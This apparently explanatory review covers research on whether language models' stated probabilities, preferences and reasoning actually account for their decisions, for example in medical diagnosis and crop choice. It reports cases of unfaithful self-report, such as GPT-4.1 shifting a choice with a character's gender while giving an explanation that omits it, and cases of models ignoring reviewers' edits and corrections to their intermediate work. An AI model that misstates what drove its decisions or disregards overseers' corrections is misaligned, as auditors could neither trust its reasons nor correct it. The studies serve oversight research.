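Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. That seems fair for predictions about a whole group of patients, but a discrepancy of that size can matter a lot to one patient. In the invented table, every patient has a stated probability of 0.3, but a 5% reduction in error would mean that the real risk was about 50% for the diagnosed patients (10 of 20) and 25% for the others (20 of 80).

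Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. When Yamin and colleagues adjusted the stated probabilities to match how often patients were actually ill, every combination still failed. Because this kind of adjustment changes every 0.3 to the same new value, such as 0.4, it can't distinguish between two patients who both received 0.3.

The models did better on monotonicity. Nine combinations strictly passed, six were consistent with a weak pass, and Llama on fever was the only violation. So decisions usually change in the expected direction as the stated probabilities change, even where those probabilities don't fully account for the decisions.

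Llama's stated probabilities were also less stable. Telling Llama that its score would depend on squared error changed its probabilities more than twice as much as repeating the question did. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the two changes were about the same size.

### One number behind sixteen answers

A model's probabilities and decisions might have no common basis, with each answer depending mainly on the wording of the question. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by asking nine models 16 different questions about each case. There were 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

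Three of the questions asked for a probability, either as a number, as one of five ranges or as a step on a five-step verbal scale. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, much as an examiner infers a student's ability from several answers. They call *z* a belief because it predicts what the model will do, and they leave open whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense.

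For each decision, they assume that the probability of acting rises with *z*:

logit P(act) = α + β × logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

The values of α and β show where the model's threshold lies and how sharply the model applies it. For example, with α = 4.4 and β = 2, the model screens about 18% of the time when *z* is 0.05, half the time when it is 0.1 and about 84% when it is 0.2. A larger β would make the model's choices change more abruptly around 0.1.

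Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. They measured the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions, which is some evidence against a second consideration that affects the decisions but not the probabilities.

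The numerical probability also predicted the decision well on its own. For the best models, its predictive performance above chance was over 90% of that of all the other answers combined. This is encouraging for an auditor who sees only that number, but it doesn't prove that the number drives the decision, because the model bases both on the same patient file. If older patients get higher probabilities and more screening, one will predict the other even if the model never uses its probability to decide.

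### Equivalent questions, different thresholds

Most of the decision questions came in sets of three that should have the same answer. In one, the model was told to screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 20%. In another, it was told that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In the third, it was offered a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not. All three imply a threshold of 20% for anyone who maximises expected value.

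The strongest models came close to treating the bet and the equivalent instruction alike, but weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet than to act on the instruction. Among the three models for which Smolin and Wilder show the thresholds, GPT-5.6 Terra was nearest to the instructed values and Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, was furthest away.

Smolin and Wilder argue that even these weaker models can have one underlying belief, which they convert into actions differently depending on the question. This makes the stated probability harder to use. If a small model states 0.25 and the instructed threshold is 0.20, a reader would expect it to act, but it may decline because the question mentions a bet. The stated probability could still be a good guide to which patients the model rates as riskier, but it wouldn't show how high the risk must be before the model acts.

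### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Models that reason before answering can reach different conclusions about the same case on different runs. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages.

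For example, a model might answer 0.4 or 0.5 after writing a passage that focuses on a patient's age, and 0.2 or 0.3 after writing one that focuses on the absence of high blood pressure. Answers that followed the same passage usually predicted each other better than answers that followed different passages.

An audit that asks for the probability in a separate conversation may mislead even if the model reports it sincerely, because the run that gave the probability may have noticed the patient's blood pressure while the run that made the decision didn't. If the audit instead asks in the same conversation after the decision, the model may give a number that justifies its recommendation. A developer could avoid both problems by saving the reasoning and continuing from it in two copies of the conversation, asking for the probability in one and the decision in the other.

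### How both findings can be true

Yamin and colleagues found that the stated probability never fully accounts for the decision, while Smolin and Wilder found that one number predicts most of what a strong model does. These findings are compatible, because a number can predict most of a model's behaviour while a statistical test still detects the part it misses. Concordance depends only on how the cases are ranked, so it can be high even when the stated numbers are too coarse.

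The two studies also condition on different numbers. Yamin and colleagues use a single stated probability, which varies from one answer to the next. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, repeated answers about the same patient had a standard deviation of about 0.09. Smolin and Wilder infer their number from many answers, which averages out much of this variation.

Random variation in a model's answers is enough to make it fail the sufficiency test, even if the model has withheld nothing. Suppose a model's typical answer is 0.2 for half of its patients and 0.4 for the rest, both match the real risks, and any single answer may be 0.1 too high or too low. The patients who receive 0.3 are then a mixture of the two groups. If the model diagnoses the patients whose typical answer is 0.4 and rules out the condition in the others, then among patients who receive 0.3, 40% of those diagnosed will be ill,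 compared with 20% of the others. The action therefore gives information about who is ill beyond what the stated probability gives.

This probably explains part of what Yamin and colleagues found, but nobody has shown how much. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test with their inferred number, the average leftover information for highly capable models was below 5% on a scale that adjusts for how common the outcome is. They calculated this differently from Yamin and colleagues' reduction in error, so the two percentages aren't comparable. Their test was also easier to pass, because they inferred the number from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because Wilder worked on both.

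A developer could distinguish between these explanations by asking the model for each probability several times and running the sufficiency test on the average. If the actions add no information beyond the average, the problem was mostly noise, and showing users the average would largely fix it. Otherwise, the model's decisions use information that its stated probabilities consistently omit.

### Training a model to follow its own probabilities

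If a model's choices don't follow from its stated probabilities, a developer can try to correct this with training. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tried this with six small models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026). They wrote 200 cases from 20 public data sets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures.

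They first asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. Then they described a decision with two possible mistakes. If acting unnecessarily costs *c*FP and failing to act when the event happens costs *c*FN, acting has the lower expected cost when the probability is at least

*p*\* = *c*FP / (*c*FP + *c*FN).

In one case, a university must decide whether to support a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the university should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100 / 1,100 = 0.091. The model has to work out this threshold from the description, which might present the decision as an insurance purchase, a bet or a choice between a fixed fee and a conditional one.

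Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Mentioning the payoffs also shifted the probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation, although the evidence hadn't changed. A user who reads a recommendation therefore can't tell how much of the probability next to it reflects the student's record and how much reflects the costs.

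The researchers trained each model to repeat its own average probability and take the action that followed from it. The training used either short answers or written reasoning that included the calculation. After training with reasoning, the three most consistent models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions presented in familiar ways. Their error rates were already only 5% to 8% when they reasoned without training, so the smaller models gained more. Training on short answers reduced the shift in probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.12.

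Models trained on short answers applied the costs almost as well to new subjects as to those seen in training. They did worse on unfamiliar types of payoff, where they still contradicted their own probabilities in 16% to 43% of decisions. On these unfamiliar payoffs, three of the models trained with reasoning did worse than they had when reasoning without training. This suggests that the models partly learned to handle particular kinds of question rather than the general rule.

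Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues also removed one or both costs from half of the cases and substituted an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as how many minutes an intervention takes. The correct response is then to name whichever costs are missing and make no decision. Without training, models that answered directly classified the situation correctly in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training on short answers, the smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the others at least 93%. For five of the six models, the best system used one trained model to check for missing costs and another to decide the complete cases. It handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly from start to finish.

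This last skill could matter more in practice than applying the decision rule. When a user supplies the costs as numbers, a line of code can compare the stated probability with *p*\* and always return the decision that follows. But such code can't detect that a paragraph about insurance leaves out the cost of an uninsured loss.

### Better evidence, or only a better match?

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues point out that their measures assess coherence, not accuracy. The training never used the true outcomes as targets, so a model that badly underestimates dropout risk learns to act consistently on its underestimates. If it gives a dropout probability of 0.05 to a group of students of whom 40% drop out, it will reliably refuse them support after training.

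After training on short answers, every model's stated probability moved less from the one it gave before seeing the payoffs. A model that chose its decision first and then a convenient number to match would move its probability away from the earlier one, so the training does more than make the two answers look consistent. For decisions of a familiar kind, the stated probability therefore becomes a better guide to what the model will do, and a reviewer who disputes it is more likely to be disputing something that affects the decision.

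It is less clear whether training makes the stated probability a better guide to the patient or the student, and the results on sufficiency give a reason for concern. In the first invented table, the model that failed the test stated a probability of 0.3 for all 100 patients, yet 14 of the 20 it diagnosed were ill. Training could improve the model by teaching it to state 0.7 for those 20 patients and 0.2 for the other 80. Training could also leave every probability at 0.3 and teach the model to treat all 100 patients alike, so that its decisions no longer helped identify who was ill. The model would pass the sufficiency test in either case. Training pushes toward the second result because the target was each model's own earlier probability. Only a comparison of the decisions with real outcomes before and after training would show how much information was lost.

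## Do the stated preferences account for the decision?

A model may rank a missed illness as the worst result of a diagnosis, below a false alarm, as most doctors would, yet diagnose and clear patients as if the two mistakes were equally bad. An auditor couldn't detect this from the ranking alone, but can check for it by comparing the ranking with the model's revealed preferences, the weighting of outcomes that best explains its choices.

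### Inferring costs from choices

Let a false alarm cost 1, a missed illness *F* and a deferral *D*, and let a correct answer cost nothing. If the probability of illness is *p*, the expected cost is 1 − *p* for diagnosing the illness, *pF* for clearing the patient and *D* for deferring. Every choice by a model that minimises expected cost then puts limits on *F* and *D*. Here are three invented patients:

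| Stated probability | Choice | What the choice implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | Clear | 0.05*F* is at most *D* |
| 0.15 | Defer | *D* is at most 0.15*F* and at most 0.85 |
| 0.40 | Diagnose | *D* is at least 0.60 |

Together, these conditions put *D* between 0.60 and 0.85 and *F* between 4 and 17, so the model treats a missed illness as at least 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Testing more patients would narrow these ranges. If the model always switched from clearing to deferring at 0.1, and from deferring to diagnosing at 0.3, *D* would be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and *F* would be 0.7 / 0.1 = 7.

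Real models are less tidy, and may diagnose one patient and defer on another with the same stated probability. Economists handle this with a logit model, in which cheaper actions are more likely but not certain:

P(*a*) = exp(−*L*ₐ/β) / Σ exp(−*L*ᵦ/β).

Here *L*ₐ is the expected cost of action *a*, the sum runs over all available actions *b*, and β sets how random the choices are. With *F* = 7, *D* = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a model that gives a patient a probability of 0.25 would defer 62% of the time, diagnose 38% of the time and almost never clear. A program searches for the costs that make the observed choices most probable, much as DeLLMa's code searches for utilities that fit a ranking.

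A model's choices can determine only the ratios between its losses. If every loss and β were ten times as large, each *L*/β would stay the same, and so would every probability in the formula. A model that assigns the two mistakes losses of 1 and 7 therefore can't be distinguished from one that assigns them losses of 10 and 70 and has a β ten times as large. The ratio, which is what a doctor would want to know, is 7 in both cases.

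The inference assumes that the model uses the probabilities it states, which is a weakness because those probabilities account for its decisions imperfectly. If the model in this example uses probabilities twice as high as the ones it states, its real switching points are 0.2 and 0.6, so *D* is 0.4 and *F* is only 2. An auditor who trusted the stated numbers would greatly overestimate the weight the model gives to missing an illness.

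### What four models said and did

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the same four models and four diagnosis tasks as their sufficiency test. They also asked each model to assign numerical penalties to a false positive, a false negative and a deferral, once for the condition in general and once for particular patients. They then counted how often the model had chosen the action with the lowest expected penalty, given its stated probability and penalties. They repeated the count with penalties inferred from the model's choices.

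| Share of decisions matched by | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, for the patient | Inferred costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

Picking one of the three actions at random would match a third of the decisions, so the preferences stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were a worse guide to its decisions than chance. Showing a model a particular patient didn't consistently improve the match. All four models tended to rate a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied, so a hospital that relied on the stated preferences would expect a more cautious system than it got.

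The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because the program fitted them to the same decisions used to test them. The advantage is probably small, since each fit adjusts only two ratios. In 3 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the general stated costs matched more decisions than the inferred ones (for Llama on fever, 64.0% against 60.1%). This can happen because the program maximises the probability of the choices, not the number of matches. In those cases neither set of costs describes the model very well.

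A high match rate can also mean very little. In some of the tests, the models deferred on almost every patient, which pushed the inferred cost of deferral close to zero. Constant deferral is easy to match, but it shows little about how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, because deferring risks neither. This may have happened with GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) on diabetes, where the inferred costs matched 98.6% of decisions and the stated costs matched none. If the model nearly always deferred, a low inferred cost of deferral would explain the first figure, and stated costs that never favoured deferring would explain the second.

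The wording of the questions may also explain part of the gap. Yamin and colleagues told the model that it was helping to design a clinical decision support system and asked what the costs "should be". A model could give a sensible answer about how such a system ought to work without describing its own decisions. The two questions also treated deferral differently. The one about costs described it as sending the patient for further testing, but the one about the decision only asked whether the model could decide. A "no" may mean only that the description gave too little information, rather than that the model thought further testing was worthwhile. A fairer test would ask the model which costs it had just used and describe deferral the same way in both questions.

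### Telling a model what to value

If a model's weighing of errors is wrong or unclear, a user can state in the prompt how heavily to weigh each error. Yamin and colleagues tried several weightings and inferred new ratios from the decisions that followed. They measured movement toward the requested ratio on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a model starts out treating a missed illness as 2 times as bad as a false alarm and the prompt asks for 8 times, a move to 4 covers half the distance. A move to 16 overshoots, and a move to 1 goes in the wrong direction.

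Stated costs usually moved the ratios toward the target, but by very uneven amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, which Yamin and colleagues define as covering 80% to 120% of the distance to it. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 tended to stop short, while Llama tended to overshoot. The ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25.0% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek. The ratio between the two mistakes, which a hospital would care about most, moved away from the target more often than the cost of deferral did.

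Yamin and colleagues also tried correcting the models' beliefs by putting the patient's true probability of illness in the prompt. If this changed only the belief, the benefit should have been largest where the model's own probabilities had done the most harm. But the predicted and actual benefits were weakly negatively correlated (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 once the prediction also used preferences inferred from the new decisions, though this rise is partly built in because the benefit being predicted comes from those same decisions. Still, Yamin and colleagues conclude that the probability changed the models' effective preferences as well as their information. Given an explicit probability, the models acted as if deferring carried a larger penalty than before.

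The sample answer at the end of each prompt, included to show the format, may be a simpler explanation for some of this shift. It began "Can decide: No" in the ordinary decision prompt, but "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts that supplied a probability or a set of costs. Models often imitate samples, so this difference alone could have made them defer less. Running the prompts again with the same sample answer would show how much of the shift came from this difference.

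Mentioning costs also shifted the stated probabilities, as it did with the small Gemma and Qwen models. Llama's probabilities typically changed by 0.22 when the prompt mentioned costs, compared with 0.10 when the usual question was repeated. DeepSeek's changed by 0.16 and 0.09, respectively. The probabilities from the two versions of GPT-5 changed much less. So for at least some models, a user can't adjust the beliefs and the preferences separately through the prompt, because a sentence about either can change both.

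Supplying a probability made the decisions easier to account for. When GPT-5 with high reasoning saw the probability it had stated earlier, a single set of inferred costs matched 100% of its decisions, up from 74.6%. A crude rule such as "diagnose if the probability is above one half" would also score 100%, so the match doesn't show that the model weighed the mistakes well. But an auditor could at least infer the rule from the decisions.

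### Stated reasons and principles

Models also misdescribe their preferences in simpler choices without probabilities. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked four models, including GPT-5-mini, to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one theme, the options were drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Freedman and Toni estimated a weight for each attribute from each model's choices in 400 problems and used the weights to predict its choices in 100 new ones.

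Suppose a model's choices imply a weight of 1.5 for efficacy and 1.0 for safety. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and two levels better on safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal. Efficacy contributes 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 to the preference for A, and safety contributes 1.0 × 2 = 2.0. Safety contributes more to this choice, even though the model gives efficacy more weight in general.

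Across all the themes and settings, the weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices. This is stronger evidence than a match on decisions the program had already been given, and it shows that the choices were far from arbitrary. But the attribute the model named was the main driver in only 61.0% of cases. Many of the mismatches were close calls, in which two attributes contributed about equally and either would be a reasonable answer. The model named a different attribute 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the main driver was hardest to separate from the runner-up, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where it stood out most.

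For 314 of the mismatches, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the problem to see whether the choice changed. Removing the inferred driver changed it in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. So the stated reasons had some connection to the choice, but the inferred ones better predicted what would change it.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with the models' choices in particular situations. They wrote 23 general questions, rephrased each one ten times, and posed concrete versions of them. If a model endorses a principle in nine of the ten phrasings but follows it in only half of the concrete cases, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded. They left out a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it usually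 declined to endorse either principle.

Some of these deviations aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 answered that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then declined to steer a car into two people to save five. Someone could consistently hold both views. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which calls for an opinion about people rather than the model's own preference.

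Gu and colleagues got a more worrying result when they followed up that question by changing only the character's gender. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when it played a man called Peter, and the richer one when it played a woman called Kate with the same looks and income. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and long-term stability, and didn't mention gender. A reader of the explanation would have found nothing to object to. This is a single example, but an auditor could run the same check on any decision by changing one detail that shouldn't matter.

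### Preferences that don't carry over

One possible alternative to relying on what models say about their values is to give them small test choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They gave the models 15 sets of choices, most of them established tests from behavioural economics, such as dividing money between oneself and another person. They then had the models play three games for tokens with a scripted partner, and told them the rule the partner followed.

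In one of the games, each player decides how many tokens to contribute to a common project. Say a contributed token returns 0.6 to the player who gave it and 0.8 to the partner. A player who values both people's earnings equally should contribute, because the two gain 0.4 together, while one who cares only about their own earnings should keep the token.

In the test choices, all three models weighed their partner's money about equally with their own. In the games, they gave their partner's money almost no weight and the environment less weight than in the test choices. Poor planning over several rounds can't explain all of this, because in the last round, with nothing left to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than their test choices predicted.

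This result bears on DeLLMa more directly than the others do, because DeLLMa's rankings are also hypothetical choices between neatly described outcomes. Abels and colleagues found that such choices can be a poor guide to what a model does when its goals compete. But the two settings differ in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Abels and colleagues also fitted parameters for mistakes, such as short-sighted planning, alongside the preferences, and they acknowledge that the data can't always separate mistakes from preferences.

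Telling the models what to value worked better in some games than in others. When Abels and colleagues instructed the models to care only about the environment, the inferred environmental weight averaged 0.985 out of 1 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but only 0.423 in a game about a shared resource. Part of that gap may arise because conserving the resource can also earn the player money, which makes it harder to tell from a player's choices whether the motive is money or the environment.

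A model's behaviour in one game predicted its behaviour in another fairly well. In most comparisons, a fit to its choices in one game predicted its choices in a different game at least as accurately as assuming that it followed its instructions perfectly. An auditor who wants to know how a model will weigh competing goals should therefore look first at its decisions in situations similar to those it will face.

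*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses a method close to DeLLMa's. It asks models to choose between pairs of outcomes from all areas of life, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse, and fits utilities to their answers. Yamin and colleagues contrast these choices with their own tasks, where a model picks an action without knowing how it will turn out. They report that costs inferred from such actions describe a model's behaviour much better than the costs it states. But the stated preferences they tested were numbers the model wrote down. Utilities fitted to many comparisons might describe its behaviour better than those numbers do, since a model can compare outcomes consistently and still be bad at putting a number on the difference.

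### People misreport their preferences too

Gu and colleagues note that economists and marketing researchers have long known that what people say they prefer often differs from what they choose. A doctor might say that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm but order tests as if it were three times as bad. Yamin and colleagues didn't ask doctors the same questions, so their results don't show whether doctors would have described their own decisions any better than GPT-5 did.

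Abels and colleagues offer one reason to treat people and models differently. Researchers trust preference tests for people because the scores are reliable and predict what people do when real money is at stake. In the evidence so far, models' answers shift with the wording and often fail to predict their choices on other tasks. A test can therefore be good for people and bad for models, even if people are far from perfect at describing themselves.

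The objection also matters less for an audit than it first appears. When hospitals approve a doctor's decisions, they usually rely on the doctor's training, a record of past cases and being able to ask for an explanation, rather than on a list of the doctor's values. An audit through stated preferences depends much more on the statement itself, so the same amount of misreporting does more damage. But a model is much easier to test than a doctor, because a developer can show it the same patient hundreds of times and change one detail at a time.

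### What a ranking that looks right can show

In DeLLMa, people and GPT-4 mostly agreed on the ranking. Code calculates the recommendation from that ranking, so an auditor who checks the ranking is checking something that affects the decision.

Even then, the order of the outcomes may not determine the decision. Ranking a missed illness below a false alarm shows only that *F*, how many times worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, is greater than 1. If the system can't defer, it should diagnose any patient whose probability of illness is above 1 / (1 + *F*), which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of being ill. With *F* = 2, the system clears them all and misses about 100 illnesses. With *F* = 20, it diagnoses them all and raises about 900 false alarms. Both values fit that ranking, so a doctor who approved the ranking could be shocked by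 either result.

If the model picks the action itself, a sensible ranking is weaker evidence still. It shows that the model can describe sensible priorities, but not that it acts on them. The ranking is still useful to check, because a model that ranked a false alarm below a missed illness would be a clear warning. To find out whether the model acts on its stated priorities, the auditor needs past decisions made with the same prompt that the hospital uses, since changing the prompt can change the weighing. Sorting them by stated probability shows roughly where the model switches from clearing to deferring and from deferring to diagnosing. If it switches at 0.1 and 0.3, as in the first example, the auditor can tell the doctors that the system treats a missed illness as about 7 times as bad as a false alarm, and ask whether they accept that. If the model defers on nearly everyone, the auditor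 can't tell from past decisions whether it acts on its stated priorities, but the hospital has learned that the system isn't making many decisions.

Doctors may well favor the preferences a model states over the ones its decisions reflect. In that case, the hospital can have code apply the approved preferences to each stated probability, although any error in the probabilities would still affect decisions about the patient's care.

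## Does the decision change when an intermediate judgment is changed?

A farmer reads a forecast that drought will continue with probability 0.8, disagrees, and changes the figure to 0.5. In the earlier example with avocados and grapes, code would recalculate the expected utilities as 5.5 for avocados and 4.5 for grapes, and the recommendation would switch from grapes to avocados. If a model reads the edited forecast and writes the recommendation itself, it doesn't have to use the new figure and may well recommend grapes again.

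### Judgments that lean one way

When code computes the choice, it always uses the changed number. But the other numbers may still be biased toward an option that the model already favoured. Suppose a favourable market report on grapes leads the model to give them a utility of 8 instead of 5 in a season without drought. After the farmer corrects the forecast, grapes still win, by 6.0 to 5.5. The correction took effect, but the recommendation still reflects the report's favourable tone. This can happen without any deception by the model, since one upbeat paragraph can push several of its answers in the same direction.

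DeLLMa has a further problem because GPT-4 is given its own forecast when it ranks the outcomes. If the farmer later changes a label and the software only draws new scenarios, the utilities still come from rankings GPT-4 made when given the old label. Fully correcting the decision would require new rankings, which might differ from the first ones for reasons unrelated to the farmer's edit.

### Replacing DeLLMa's forecast

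Liu and colleagues tested how much the forecast contributes by replacing it with one that made all values of each factor equally likely. Continued drought would then have a probability of one third, whatever label the model had given it. In a second test they removed a random factor, and in a third they added a few redundant or unrepresentative ones. These runs used 16 scenarios per action, so the full system scores lower here than its best result, 73.3%.

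| Correct crop choices | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own forecast | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| All values equally likely | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| One factor missing | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Extra factors | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

The gap between the first two rows is two of the 120 problems for GPT-4, two for Gemini and ten for Claude. Liu and colleagues conclude that DeLLMa appears robust to poor forecasts with GPT-4 and Gemini. This robustness helps accuracy, but if discarding the forecast hardly changes how often the system is right, checking it carefully may not achieve much either. Accuracy seems to depend mostly on the rankings, so a reviewer with limited time should probably spend most of it checking them.

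But this result has other possible explanations. GPT-4's forecast for that season was about as informative as equal probabilities, so replacing it with equal probabilities removed little information. A forecast that a hydrologist had corrected might matter more. Liu and colleagues also don't say whether GPT-4 still saw its original labels while it ranked the outcomes in this test. If it did, the forecast could have influenced the choices through the rankings even after the code stopped using it.

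The most important missing figure is the number of individual choices that changed. GPT-4 got 72 problems right with its own forecast and 70 with equal probabilities. The forecast may have changed only two recommendations, or it may have corrected 50 and made 48 correct ones wrong, which would give the same percentages. In the second case, the forecast affected most of the recommendations, and a reviewer would have good reason to check it. Liu and colleagues could find out which happened by comparing the two lists of choices.

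### Which judgment to check first

Sensitivity analysis shows which judgment matters for a particular farmer's decision, which an average over 120 problems can't show. It works by changing an input until the recommendation changes. In the avocado and grape example, grapes score 4.2 and avocados 3.4 when the probability of drought is 0.8. The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others held fixed, before avocados scored higher.

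| Judgment | Current value | Avocados win if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of drought | 0.8 | below 0.67 |
| Utility of avocados in a drought | 2 | above 3 |
| Utility of grapes in a drought | 4 | below 3 |
| Utility of avocados otherwise | 9 | above 13 |
| Utility of grapes otherwise | 5 | below 1 |

The first threshold comes from setting the two expected utilities equal. If *p* is the probability of drought, then

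2*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 5(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 2/3. A reviewer should check this judgment first, because a competent hydrologist could easily say 0.6. The two utilities for a drought come next. The farmer can ignore most disputes about seasons without drought, since even a large error there would leave the recommendation unchanged.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that change the decision. Lowering the probability of drought to 0.72 leaves grapes ahead, and so does raising the utility of avocados in a drought to 2.5. With both changes, avocados have the higher expected utility, 4.32 to 4.28.

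A reviewer should also consider how much expected utility a mistake would lose. If the true probability of drought is 0.6, planting grapes loses 0.4 units (4.8 − 4.4). If it is 0.3, the loss is 2.2. The options are nearly equal close to the threshold, so a recommendation that flips easily isn't necessarily dangerous. The farmer should worry if a plausible value lies far past the threshold.

This kind of analysis takes little computation when code computes the choice. In DeLLMa, the code could keep the seasons it has already drawn and give the dry ones more or less weight, without calling GPT-4 again. The result would still reflect any influence the old forecast had on the rankings.

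### When the model reads the edited judgment

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested how editing a model's intermediate work affects the final answer it then gives. They chose tasks in which the answer follows mechanically from that work. In one, the model marks six to eight items of a chemistry rubric true or false, and the student's score is the sum of the weights of the true items. If a teacher flips an item, exactly one new score is correct. The other tasks were checking claims by answering sub-questions, using a query to check statements against a table, and tracing a short computer program line by line.

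The experiments covered 12 models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families. The table gives results for three of the larger models on three of the tasks. The first figure in each cell is how often the final answer matched the model's own intermediate work, and the second is how often it matched the edited version.

| | Grading chemistry | Checking claims | Tracing code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
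| Llama 3.1 70B | 70%, then 77% | 81%, then 74% | 60%, then 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85%, then 86% | 85%, then 60% | 66%, then 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83%, then 83% | 45%, then 12% | 74%, then 17% |

All three models followed edits to the chemistry rubric about as well as they followed their own marks. On the code task, the largest model's match rate fell from 74% to 17%. Somov and colleagues suggest that a strong model can work out the program's result from the code without the trace. The rubric is harder to bypass because the model needs the marked items to calculate the score. A farming pipeline probably falls between the two, since a model can recommend a crop from the market report alone but may also use the forecast.

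Somov and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the gap between how often the answer matched the rubric before the edit and how often it matched both before and after. This gap averaged around 20 percentage points on three of the four tasks. It somewhat overstates how often models ignore edits, because a model that makes occasional arithmetic mistakes is more likely to fail at least one of two tests than to fail a single test. For example, Qwen3 32B has a gap of 10 points on chemistry even though it followed the edited rubrics slightly more often than its own.

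The finding about corrections is more worrying for oversight, because reviewers edit judgments to fix mistakes. Models followed edits that repaired incorrect work less often than edits that introduced an error into correct work, most clearly in chemistry grading and the table task. Part of the difference may arise because a model only needs correcting where it has already made a mistake, and those cases are probably harder. Even if so, a teacher who corrects a model's judgment may still find that the grade doesn't change.

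Telling the models more firmly to use the edited work helped only a little. Training them to follow edits helped substantially, and having them pass the edited work to a program that computed the answer largely removed the problem. The models in the main tests answered without extended reasoning, and none was a leading model of 2026, so current systems may follow edits better. Even so, a developer who can write the last step as code has little reason to leave it to a model.

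### Edits to a chain of thought

Many systems have no rubric or forecast to edit, only a chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced some of the standard tests. The researchers cut the chain short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. In one example, the inserted mistake clearly affected the answer. The question was about a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

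In many other cases, the answer didn't change. On three sets of school science questions, the written reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with over 60% on algebra problems. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning. That fits Somov and colleagues' later result on code, since a model that can answer without written reasoning has less need to use it.

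Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern with Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. They took questions the model had answered correctly, corrupted one step and made it continue from there.

| Task | Accuracy without edits | Followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
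| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Among the exam subjects, which all used the same format, the share ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Reviewers can most easily spot a mistake in an easy step, but on easy problems the model is least likely to change its answer when someone edits the step. A mistake in a written step also does less damage on those problems.

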